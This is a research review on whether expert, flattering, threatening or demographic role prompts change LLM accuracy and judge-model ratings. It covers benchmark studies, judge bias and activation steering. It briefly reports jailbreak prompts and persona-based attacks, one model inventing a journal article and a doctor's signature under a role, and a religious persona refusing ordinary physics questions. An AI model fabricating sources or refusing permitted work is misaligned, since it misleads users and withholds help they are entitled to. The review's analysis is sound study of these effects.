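The largest gain was close to 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The prompt began "You are an expert at academic questions", then told the model that it desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would earn a billion dollars for doing well. Any of these elements could have helped, including the reminder about checking work.

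Gemini 2.0 Flash is also the only model that gained from the "world-class expert" prompts on MMLU-Pro. Having two such results makes pure luck less likely, although they share some questions and may share the same weakness in the baseline. Five of the eight prompt additions changed the model's MMLU-Pro score significantly, so it seems unusually sensitive to added text. That sensitivity would explain its gains at least as well as a special response to expert framing would.

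Meincke and colleagues found much larger changes on individual questions, from a 36-point gain to a 35-point loss. If those figures describe single models, chance may account for many of these changes. When a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 25 runs typically differ by about 14 points by chance, and the largest of several thousand such differences would be much bigger.

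Dobariya and Kumar also tested threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Compared with no opening, the threats lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on GPT-5-nano, 6.7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 2.1 on GPT-4o. They raised it by 1.3 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is seven or eight of the 570 questions. That gain was consistent across ten runs, but every run used the same questions, so it may not carry over to others.

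Emotional language without a threat or reward has very little effect. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short sentences expressing the user's happiness, anger or other emotions before questions from six benchmarks. On the math problems in GSM8K, no emotion changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3 by more than half a point, though GPT-OSS lost up to 1.8 points. Rewriting the problem, by contrast, lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Emotion's effects varied most on a test of social reasoning, but no emotion consistently helped.

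Zhao and colleagues also tested whether stronger words have stronger effects, which is relevant to superlatives like "world-class". They put "I am happy", "I am very happy" or "I am extremely happy" before medical exam questions, and did the same for five other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline at every strength.

Encouragement did slightly better in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o mini's accuracy on factual questions rose from 91% to 93% with encouraging sentences written by people, and from 89.0% to 89.5% with sentences written by the model itself. But accuracy without any emotional sentence ranged from 89% to 93% across the study's comparisons, so the gains are within the baseline's variation. The researchers ran no significance tests.

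They also report that positive emotions make the model more sycophantic. To measure this, they had GPT-4o mini give feedback on arguments, math solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence, and then judge which feedback was more positive. With encouragement written by the model, it rated the encouraged feedback as more positive 73% of the time for math and just over 60% for arguments and poems. With encouragement written by people, the figures were 48% for math, 53% for arguments and 39% for poems. The effect depends on who wrote the sentences, and warmer feedback isn't necessarily less accurate.

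### Evidence on the models of 2026

No published experiment appears to compare "You are the best scientist in the world" with no prompt, or with "You are a scientist", on questions with an answer key. No study seems to have measured how role prompts affect the benchmark accuracy of the strongest models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Basil and colleagues tested much older models in the Wharton persona study. The dated OpenAI versions they list range from July 2024 to April 2025. Dobariya and Kumar published their flattery results in 2026, but the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5-nano, a small model from an earlier generation.

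Researchers have tested roles on some models released in 2026, but on open-ended tasks. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They ran each request with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also added explicit rules to each task, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of sentences, and used a program to check whether the replies followed them.

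On every model, adding the role lowered the share of replies that followed all the rules, by 17 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 on GPT-5.4 and 29 on Gemini 3 Flash. Roles can therefore still substantially change how recent models behave. This doesn't show that the models would get more science questions wrong, since a correct reply can still break a rule, such as a ban on commas.

Praise probably has only a small effect on how accurately the newest models answer multiple-choice questions. In the second study by Kumar and Dobariya, flattery changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points when the models wrote out their reasoning, and Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers. Easy questions would hide any remaining effect. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone on the 50-question test, so a prompt could hardly improve its score. A useful test of current models would need questions they often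 get wrong, and enough of them to detect a difference of one or two points.

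## Open-ended tasks rated by a judge model

The "world-class expert" experiments used questions with one correct option, but most people who give a model a role want something like an email, a plan or an explanation. These tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually have a judge model rate the answers. Role prompts often look better on these ratings than on multiple-choice tests, but a role changes an answer's style, which also affects the judge model's ratings.

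### How judge models score answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), describes three ways to use a judge model. (This is not the team that tested 162 roles.) The judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer against a correct solution. When GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

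A judge model measures what people like reasonably well, but it measures correctness less well. In 20 trials on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right 14 times. When it was given a reference solution, it did so three times. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it.

Style can also change a rating when the content stays the same. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating each list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two human raters picked markdown 57% of the time on average, while four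 of the five judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. The judges differed more on length. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to favour padded answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones.

An expert persona is likely to give answers other features that sway judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists an authoritative tone among them, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) mentions fake references. This may be why GPT-4 preferred the expert-prompted answers in Xu and colleagues' study by about two to one, while Vaugrante and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by only 1%.

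### Gains and losses in the PRISM study

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, used both judged tasks and multiple-choice questions. They tested six open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and two small reasoning models trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Eight of the twelve personas were experts, one for each category of MT-Bench. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

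On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to come from only one of the six models. Hu and colleagues don't name it, but its baseline is almost identical to Qwen2.5-7B's. Even the smaller drop means about 500 more wrong answers on MMLU's 14,042 questions, far too many to be due to chance.

On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B rated the answers on the usual scale of 1 to 10. With the longest personas, ratings rose in five of the eight categories. Extraction (pulling information out of a text) gained 0.65 points, STEM 0.60 and reasoning 0.40, and writing and role-play also improved. Ratings fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in math. These figures also seem to come from Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't fully match the paper's detailed results for that model, which show extraction gaining only 0.20 and humanities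 losing 0.85.

Each category has only ten questions, so a single answer can change the average a lot. For example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given the math persona, and its rating dropped from 9 to 1.5. That drop alone would lower the category average by 0.75 points, more than the 0.65 points gained in extraction or lost in coding.

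The detailed results also show how much the effect depends on the model. The table gives the change in each model's rating when it received the expert persona for the category.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
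| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Math | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Average | −0.03 | +0.23 | −1.58 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that expert personas consistently help with tasks such as writing and role-play. Llama's results mostly fit that pattern, but Mistral's ratings fell in every category. However, Mistral's baseline math score, with no persona, was oddly high. It was 9.05, compared with Qwen's 8.50, even though Mistral's MMLU accuracy was 12 points lower. If the judge overrated Mistral's baseline answers, the losses in the table are too large.

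### Reasoning models gain from any persona

Every persona, whatever its subject, raised the two reasoning models' ratings in reasoning, coding and STEM. The averages below compare the matching expert with the mean of all twelve personas.

| Category | No persona | Average of all twelve personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
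| STEM | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |

Any persona produced most of the gain in reasoning and coding, and in STEM the matching expert did slightly worse than the average persona, so expertise can't be the main cause. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured text before the question leads these models to reason at greater length, because they were trained largely on written reasoning about such subjects.

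The shared baseline may also have scored low by chance, which would make all twelve personas look better. The researchers ran the models again with an empty system prompt, which gives a second measurement without a persona. Reasoning and coding scored even lower in that run, at 4.98 and 5.15, so chance is a less likely explanation for their gains. STEM scored 6.23, and little of its gain remains when measured against that score. To confirm that the added text is responsible, the researchers would need to test a passage of the same length that assigns no role.

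### Whether following instructions interferes with recall

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains and losses to how models are trained. A model learns facts and basic reasoning in pretraining. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, match a tone, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests. They propose that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions, which improves tone and format but interferes with recall.

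Some of their results fit this idea. Longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more than short ones. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts written to get around a model's safety training, a long "safety monitor" persona raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more out of 79. But this persona also told the model to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", and that instruction might raise refusals just as much without a role.

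The explanation is less convincing for the mixed results on MT-Bench. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses in math to poorer recall and logic, and the gains in reasoning to better formatting. Yet they also list reasoning without examples among the abilities that come from pretraining, which, by their explanation, a persona should harm. They seem to have sorted the tasks after seeing which scores rose, which would let the explanation fit almost any result.

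The losses on MMLU may not reflect worse recall either. A program compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so the models didn't write answers. On social science, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the persona made Llama favour a particular letter. The persona for social science was the researchers' "helpful assistant" description, not a subject expert. According to their appendix, they also used it for MMLU's "other" subjects, where Llama scored 68.0%.

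Ji and colleagues found that personas made all eight of their models worse at obeying explicit rules. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of a reply, such as required keywords or a word limit, and less for rules about titles and section labels. Longer replies didn't account for the drop. These results are evidence against the general idea that personas strengthen instruction-following, but not a direct test of it, since the models were different and the role was in the user's request.

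Researchers could directly test whether following instructions interferes with recall by putting a persona, a role-free instruction about tone, or an irrelevant passage of equal length before the same questions. If it does interfere, only the persona and the tone instruction should lower accuracy. Base models, which have had no instruction training, should lose no accuracy in any condition. Researchers would also need to shuffle the answer options, to catch a preference for one letter, and ask for the same facts in open questions with an answer key. Testing how well the same models follow explicit rules would show whether they follow instructions better as their recall gets worse.

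Hu and colleagues used their findings to build PRISM, a method that applies personas selectively. The model writes practice questions, answers them with and without a persona, and judges each pair of answers twice, once in each order. When the persona answer wins both times, PRISM trains a small set of added weights to reproduce it without the persona text. A gate then routes each new question to either the original model or the model with the added weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate used the added weights for only about 6% of MMLU questions, so MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The average MT-Bench rating rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

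The comparison in both orders replaced an earlier version in which the model scored each answer separately. In that version, Mistral preferred its own math persona's answers in 68 of 100 cases, although Qwen3-32B rated the same persona 2.95 points worse in math than no persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's preference for wordy answers. Their MT-Bench results still come from a judge that scores answers separately, but that judge isn't rating its own answers.

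### Expert roles add depth and reduce clarity

Xiao and colleagues' best method of choosing a role made no significant difference to the average rating. An average can hide changes that cancel out, but they also reported scores for six separate qualities. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each quality out of five without being told which prompt had produced the answer.

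The researchers compared no role with three kinds of expert prompt. The first was a general instruction such as "You are an expert economist". The other two used a prompt from the researchers' set of 38 detailed roles. For the second kind, a program chose the role closest in meaning to the question. For the third, the program shortlisted close matches and Gemini Flash picked the most suitable.

| Quality | Score with no role | Change: general expert | Change: closest role | Change: role picked from shortlist |
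|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Safety | 4.69 | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Time-sensitive correctness | 3.95 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Average | 4.39 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

Every expert prompt made the answers seem deeper and less clear. The average score barely changed because it weights each quality equally. A specialist who wants detail might prefer the answers written with a role, and a beginner might prefer those written without one.

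The detailed prompts encouraged specialist framing and professional terminology, which could raise depth scores and lower clarity scores even without a role. The much plainer general expert instruction still produced about two-thirds of the largest gain in depth, with roughly half the loss in clarity. Answers written with the detailed roles were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. The lower clarity scores show that the judge didn't simply reward length, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour professional terminology. If so, part of the gain in depth reflects vocabulary. The accuracy scores are also the judge's ratings, because the questions had no answer key.

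Whether a role helped depended partly on the kind of question. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the average score on a five-point scale was 4.403 with a role from the shortlist and 4.376 without one, a very small gain. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the average was 4.319 with a role and 4.435 without. Caution and structure are useful in medical advice but can get in the way of a simple explanation.

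### When a higher rating reflects a better answer

A higher rating is most trustworthy when style is part of what the user asked for. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The judge gave the plain version 7 and the version written in the role of a professional writer 9. The second email had a subject line and listed three points for the supervisor to comment on. A reader can see that these additions are useful without checking any facts.

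Ji and colleagues removed the role from each request and turned the request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The judge applied the same checklist to answers with and without the role. On four Qwen3.5 models, the role raised expert depth by 0.965 points on a five-point scale, or 0.357 points after adjusting for answer length. The adjustment may remove some real improvement, since a fuller answer can be a better one, but length alone can't explain the remaining gain. Three people who didn't know which answers came from a role gave depth scores similar to the judge's. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no increase in depth.

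Judge models agreed less about correctness than about completeness. Ji and colleagues had four judge models score the same 200 pairs of answers. All four rated the answers written with a role prompt as more complete, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. On correctness, Qwen and Gemini rated those answers higher, by 0.08 and 0.02, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them lower, by 0.07 and 0.15. Showing that a role makes answers more correct therefore requires an answer key or expert checking.

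An answer can earn a high score for depth by making things up. In one case, a user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. The model refused when it had no role but wrote the study when given the role of "Medical Researcher", and its scores for depth and completeness rose from 1 to 5. However, it also invented a journal article and the signature of a senior doctor at a named medical centre. The problem showed up on the checklist for unsupported details, but a single overall rating could have hidden it.

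*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with clinicians. It tested five medical models in roles such as emergency physician and emergency nurse. Three judge models rated answers given in medical roles as safer than answers given as a helpful assistant or with no persona. Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers on which the judges had been unanimous. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of safety comparisons. Their confidence about the quality of the reasoning was low for 95.9% of responses, so the study doesn't show whether the judges were right about reasoning.

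The same study had correct answers for one task, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary care cases. The judges' preference for the medical roles' explanations also weakened or disappeared in primary care, so their ratings partly tracked accuracy. However, the roles made models more likely to call any case an emergency, which would raise accuracy wherever most cases are emergencies. The judges compared explanations for one case at a time, without seeing the correct answer, so they could not easily detect that tendency.

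Small differences in ratings are especially hard to interpret. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that judge models generally chose the same best AI system as medical specialists but ranked the others differently. Agreement with the specialists' rankings averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Two prompts for the same model often differ less in ratings than two systems do, so a gain of a few hundredths of a point from one judge is weak evidence that a role improves medical advice.

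## Why roles lower scores more easily than they raise them

In the larger experiments, expert prompts rarely raised accuracy much, but toddler and layperson prompts often lowered it. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that even roles that don't mention ability can cause large losses, though the models tested are now long out of date.

The study tested 19 personas defined by disability, religion, race, gender or politics, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Democrat", on about 4,200 questions from 22 MMLU subjects, a sports reasoning test and a set of programming problems. The main results are for a June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, averaged over three wordings of the persona prompt and three runs of each. The baseline was a "human" persona, which scored about the same as no persona.

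The physically disabled and religious personas each lowered accuracy by more than 35% on average. These losses are relative, so a 35% loss would take a model from 60% to 39%. The religious persona lowered the baseline score by 69% in college chemistry, and the disabled persona lowered it by 64% in high school world history. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant loss overall.

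Some of the loss came from open refusals. When given the religious persona, for example, the model declined a physics question on the grounds that its beliefs centred on faith and it lacked the expertise. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's, but less than 11% for personas based on politics, race or gender.

To look for silent errors, the researchers compared pairs of personas on questions that the model had answered in both roles, and still found large gaps. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter persona. Some of that gap could be luck, because the subject has only 99 questions and the gap is one of the larger ones among five pairs of personas and 24 tests, with one run each. If the Obama supporter persona got 35 questions right, the Trump supporter persona got about 14 fewer.

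The wording of the prompts probably made the losses larger. One version told the model that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and another required "strict accordance with the nature of this identity". A model that associates being religious with knowing little chemistry would lower its score by following these instructions. The study therefore doesn't show how much a plain "You are a religious person" would lower scores.

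Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent the accuracy losses by adding a sentence to the prompt. Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human had little or no effect. Giving the persona a relevant job worked much better. As "a physically disabled historian", the model recovered much of the lost accuracy on history questions, which suggests that the original persona had kept it from using knowledge it still had.

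### Smaller losses on later models

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the 2023 study, showed much smaller differences. Five of the 12 personas tested on it had a significant effect, compared with 10 of 12 on Llama 2.

No exact replication on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist, but *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) includes a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In ten MMLU subjects, eight personas, including "female", "Asian" and "Black", scored within 7 points above or below a basic prompt. On average, the basic prompt scored 64.2% and the personas between 62.2% and 64.9%. None of the eight personas was disabled or religious, so the test can't show whether the largest losses have disappeared.

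*The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports a related experiment in which demographic details described the user rather than the model. On a test of managing emotions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower for female users, and the drop was almost three times as large when the model answered without reasoning first. Across models, scores were not consistently higher or lower for any group.

### The model as a simulator of characters

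*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers one possible explanation for why a role can keep a model from showing what it knows. A base model learns to continue text written by and about many kinds of people. When the text describes a speaker, the most plausible continuation is something that speaker would say. In the paper's terms, the model is a simulator, and the speakers are characters it can produce.

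A conversation leaves many characters possible for the model and gradually narrows them down, rather than starting with one fixed character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer twice, the chatbot may name two different objects, each consistent with its earlier replies. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies the idea to role prompts, which make characters suited to a task more likely.

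A simplified formula, which is not from either paper, shows why this would make losses easier than gains. Let $a_c$ be the accuracy of character $c$ on a test and $w_c(r)$ the weight that the model gives that character under prompt $r$. The weights add up to one, and the model's accuracy is

$$A(r)=\sum_c w_c(r)\,a_c \le \max_c a_c.$$

Suppose a model can answer as a specialist who gets 80% of questions right, an ordinary person who gets 50%, or someone who knows little and gets 20%. The table compares a base model that weights all three equally with a trained assistant that puts 95% of the weight on the specialist and 5% on the ordinary person.

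| Model | No role | Specialist role | Role that knows little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 80% (+30 points) | 20% (−30 points) |
| Trained assistant | 78.5% | 80% (+1.5 points) | 20% (−58.5 points) |

If this account is right, expert roles should help base models most. The benchmark experiments described so far used models trained to follow instructions, so they don't test that prediction.

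The account also implies that a role can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Even when it plays a knowledgeable assistant, it may say that France are the champions.

But a role can suppress knowledge the model has. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities, so any one character may use only part of it. The disabled historian result fits this well, because the same model did much better on history questions when the prompt gave the character a reason to know history.

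### Why praise has little left to add

Developers train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and train reasoning models on problems where a program can check the result. Much of this training uses ordinary questions with no role attached. If working carefully or checking the result leads to more correct answers, training makes those habits the model's default. Calling the model excellent in a prompt then encourages behaviour it already shows without the prompt.

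A model that answers a question correctly in half its runs may still have room to improve, but "You are the best scientist in the world" contains no information about which of its possible answers is correct. A toddler role, however, calls for a different kind of answer, and a model trained to follow instructions will often give one.

### Expert roles lie close to the default assistant

Researchers can check part of this account by looking at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A persona may shift these numbers in a consistent way, called a direction.

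Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped activation directions for 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They used a judge model to remove replies that didn't express the role. They then averaged the activations over each role's remaining replies and looked for the main ways these averages differed between roles.

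In all three models, roles differed most along a range from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or ghost, to professional roles, such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The model's default assistant was within 3% of the professional end of that range. A professional role therefore moves the model only slightly from its default, much less than a poet or a fool does.

The replies showed the same pattern. Lu and colleagues selected 50 roles near the assistant end, including lawyer, researcher and debugger. Models given these roles typically still identified as an AI and offered help in the field. Qwen, in the role of an economist, described being born in São Paulo only when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end.

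Much of this structure seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. When the researchers ran the same replies through the base version of Gemma 2, they found nearly identical directions. When they pushed two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often completed the phrase "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists and consultants. This supports the idea that training selects from characters the base model can already produce.

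However, the 240 questions asked for opinions and reactions that would differ between characters, not for facts, so distance from the default doesn't measure accuracy. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations of Qwen and Llama could move away from the assistant end. This reduced harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, including samples of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. They didn't test whether pushing a model towards an expert role raised those scores.

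### Adding an expert direction to the activations

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, did run a test of that kind. A role vector is a direction that represents a role, and they built one for each of 29 jobs from the list of 162 roles discussed earlier:

1. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku write 128 short requests that someone in the job might make, and collected 128 general requests for comparison.
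2. They ran both sets through a model, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the general average from the job's average. They repeated this at many layers (stages of the model's computation) and several token positions.
3. While the model answered 2,457 MMLU questions, they added the resulting vector to its activations, either at its original size or multiplied by three.
4. For each job and strength, they kept the layer and position that gave the best score in the job's own subject.

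If $\mu_r$ is the average activation for job $r$ and $\nu$ the average for general requests, the change to an activation $x$ is

$$x' = x + \alpha(\mu_r-\nu), \qquad \alpha = 1 \text{ or } 3.$$

Potertì and colleagues report relative changes, which can make small differences look large. The table converts some of their results to accuracy. These results are for Qwen-7B, the model they report in full, with the vector at triple strength.

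| Vector | Subject | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Mathematics | 24% | 30% |
| Electronics technician | Mathematics | 24% | 30% |
| Geneticist | Mathematics | 24% | 29% |
| Data scientist | Electrical engineering and computer science | 46% | 52% |
| Lawyer | Law | 54% | 56% |
| Doctor | Medicine | 62% | 62% |
| Psychologist | Psychology | 66% | 66% |
| Mathematician | Psychology | 66% | 57% |

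The researchers chose each role vector's layer and position using the same questions they used to report its gain, which weakens their conclusion that role vectors improve performance in the relevant subject. The lawyer vector gained about four questions out of 200, and the best of many vectors with no real effect could easily match that by luck.

The effects on mathematics are larger but harder to interpret. Without a vector, Qwen-7B scored 24%, which is no better than guessing among four options. The technician and geneticist vectors raised the score about as much as the mathematician vector did. Lucky selection can't explain that, because the researchers hadn't chosen those two for their mathematics scores. Perhaps all three vectors changed which letter the model chose most often when it guessed.

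The vectors may represent topics rather than roles, because they come from requests that a chemist, for example, might make, not from a model acting as a chemist. Potertì and colleagues checked this by adding each vector while asking the model what a symbol meant. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that only 16% of the 6,810 vectors that improved the score in their own subject steered the reply towards the role.

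Removing the statistician direction from the activations lowered accuracy in psychology from 66% to about 20%, and scores in several other subjects also fell by more than half. Such broad damage doesn't suggest that the direction contained statistical skill in particular.

### Steering with features from role prompts

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, ran 1,000 training questions through a model with and without a role, such as an excellent mathematics teacher. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find which features the role prompts activated. They then combined the 15 features that responded most strongly and often into one vector and added it to the activations at the last token of a question asked without a role.

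The researchers tested the vector on Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), using two sets of math problems and CommonsenseQA. Each test had zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt. The vector raised accuracy in 25 of 27 comparisons, whereas the best of five role prompts raised it in only 12. With four worked examples, though, most of the vector's gains were below one point. On SVAMP, Gemma 2 9B gained 0.1 points, or one question in 1,000. The vector's strength also varied between tests, and if the researchers chose it using the test questions, the smallest gains could easily be due to luck.

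The largest gains came without worked examples, where the baselines were suspiciously low. Gemma 2 9B scored 37.5% on SVAMP with only "Let's think step by step", compared with 81.2% with four worked examples. The 37.5% rose to 45.1% with the role vector and to 75.3% with the best role prompt. Replies were limited to 150 tokens, so the model may often have been cut off before answering. If so, a role could raise the score by changing the form of the reply, without improving the model's arithmetic.

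The features give some support to the idea that roles trigger reasoning. The features for the teacher prompts include mathematics, teaching, problem solving and analytical thinking, and some replies written with the vector begin with "Math is a process" or a remark about thinking step by step. But Wang and colleagues averaged activations over the whole input, including the role prompt, so a feature for mathematics could appear simply because the prompt contained the word.

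*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, by Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), separates the role from the topic more carefully. Models answered the same 90 questions in six roles, and the researchers subtracted the activations of the model's default answer to each question from those of its answer in the role. The resulting vectors were stable and could distinguish a corporate lawyer from a professor of corporate law.

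Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added a vector to Qwen2.5-7B, which raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as with a role prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was at most 7 points. A random vector of the same size had no clear effect on either model. The study measured how clearly an answer sounded like the role, not whether it was correct. No published study appears to have tested whether an expert vector built this way raises benchmark accuracy.

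### Comparing the explanations

Role prompts may change scores for reasons other than simulation. A role may lead the model to write out its reasoning, or following the role may interfere with recall. The prompt may also provide useful context, such as the topic of the question. Any change in wording may also alter some answers, regardless of meaning.

| Explanation | A result it explains well | A result it explains poorly |
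|---|---|---|
| The role selects a character | Low-ability roles lower scores | A farmer role raised algebra scores |
| The role triggers written reasoning | GPT-4 rose from 19.8% to 92.6% on Last Letter in the tests by Kim and colleagues | Roles changed scores even when models gave only a letter |
| Following the role interferes with recall | Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more | Adding "historian" to a persona restored accuracy |
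| The prompt adds useful context | Experts matched closely to a question gave small gains | A religious persona led to refusals in physics |
| Any new wording changes some answers | A persona fixed 40 AQuA answers and broke 35 | Some personas lost over a third of the baseline score across 24 tests |

More than one explanation can be right, because the results come from different tasks and models. The trigger explanation best fits the largest gains, and the simulation explanation best fits the largest losses. But the simulation explanation can fit almost any drop after the fact, since the character the model was playing might not have known the answer. A fairer test is to predict the order of the scores in advance, as the 2025 study of expertise and education did with partial success.

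Sensitivity to wording could also make losses more common than gains, without any role-play. Suppose a new prompt causes a model to replace a share $s$ of its answers with random guesses among $k$ options. If its accuracy was $A$, the expected change is

$$-s\left(A-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

A model that scores 80% on four-option questions would lose 5.5 points if 10% of its answers became guesses, while a model already at 25% would lose nothing. This could explain why irrelevant names and colours tend to lower scores slightly, which the simulation account doesn't predict. But if new wording affects only questions on which the model was already guessing, the gains and losses should roughly cancel out.

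Wording can matter a lot even when the role stays nearly the same. Wang and colleagues used five teacher prompts, and without worked examples, Gemma 2 9B's scores on SVAMP ranged from 63.5% to 75.3%. With four examples, the range narrowed to 77.3–79.4%.

One of the five prompts described a "world-renowned mathematics teacher". Without worked examples, it scored highest in three of six comparisons on math problems and lowest in one. With four examples, it was always within a point of the average for the five prompts. The prompts differed in other ways, so the phrase "world-renowned" may not have caused even the higher scores.

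## What inflated framing does to the meaning of an evaluation score

OpenAI left expert personas out of *simple-evals*, a library it published for testing language models. It described role-playing prompts such as "You are an expert software programmer" as "carryovers" from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions. It instead used plain instructions, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", and had the model write out its reasoning, because it believed this better reflected performance in realistic use. OpenAI gives no measurements to support the choice, but it fits the simulation account, which predicts that an expert role should help a base model much more than a trained assistant.

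OpenAI stopped adding models and results to the library in July 2025, so the library doesn't show what the company does now. In the existing results, OpenAI tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and reasoning models such as o3 with no system prompt because they didn't support one. It listed the prompt for other companies' models as "unknown", so someone comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that table can't tell whether the two models had the same instructions.

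### What evaluators use now

Other evaluators have also moved towards plain prompts. Lambert explains in the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that base models couldn't handle a bare question, so evaluators put several worked examples in front of it. By early 2025, they had largely dropped the examples for chat models. Lambert adds that AI companies still write custom prompts for important benchmarks and don't disclose all their formats.

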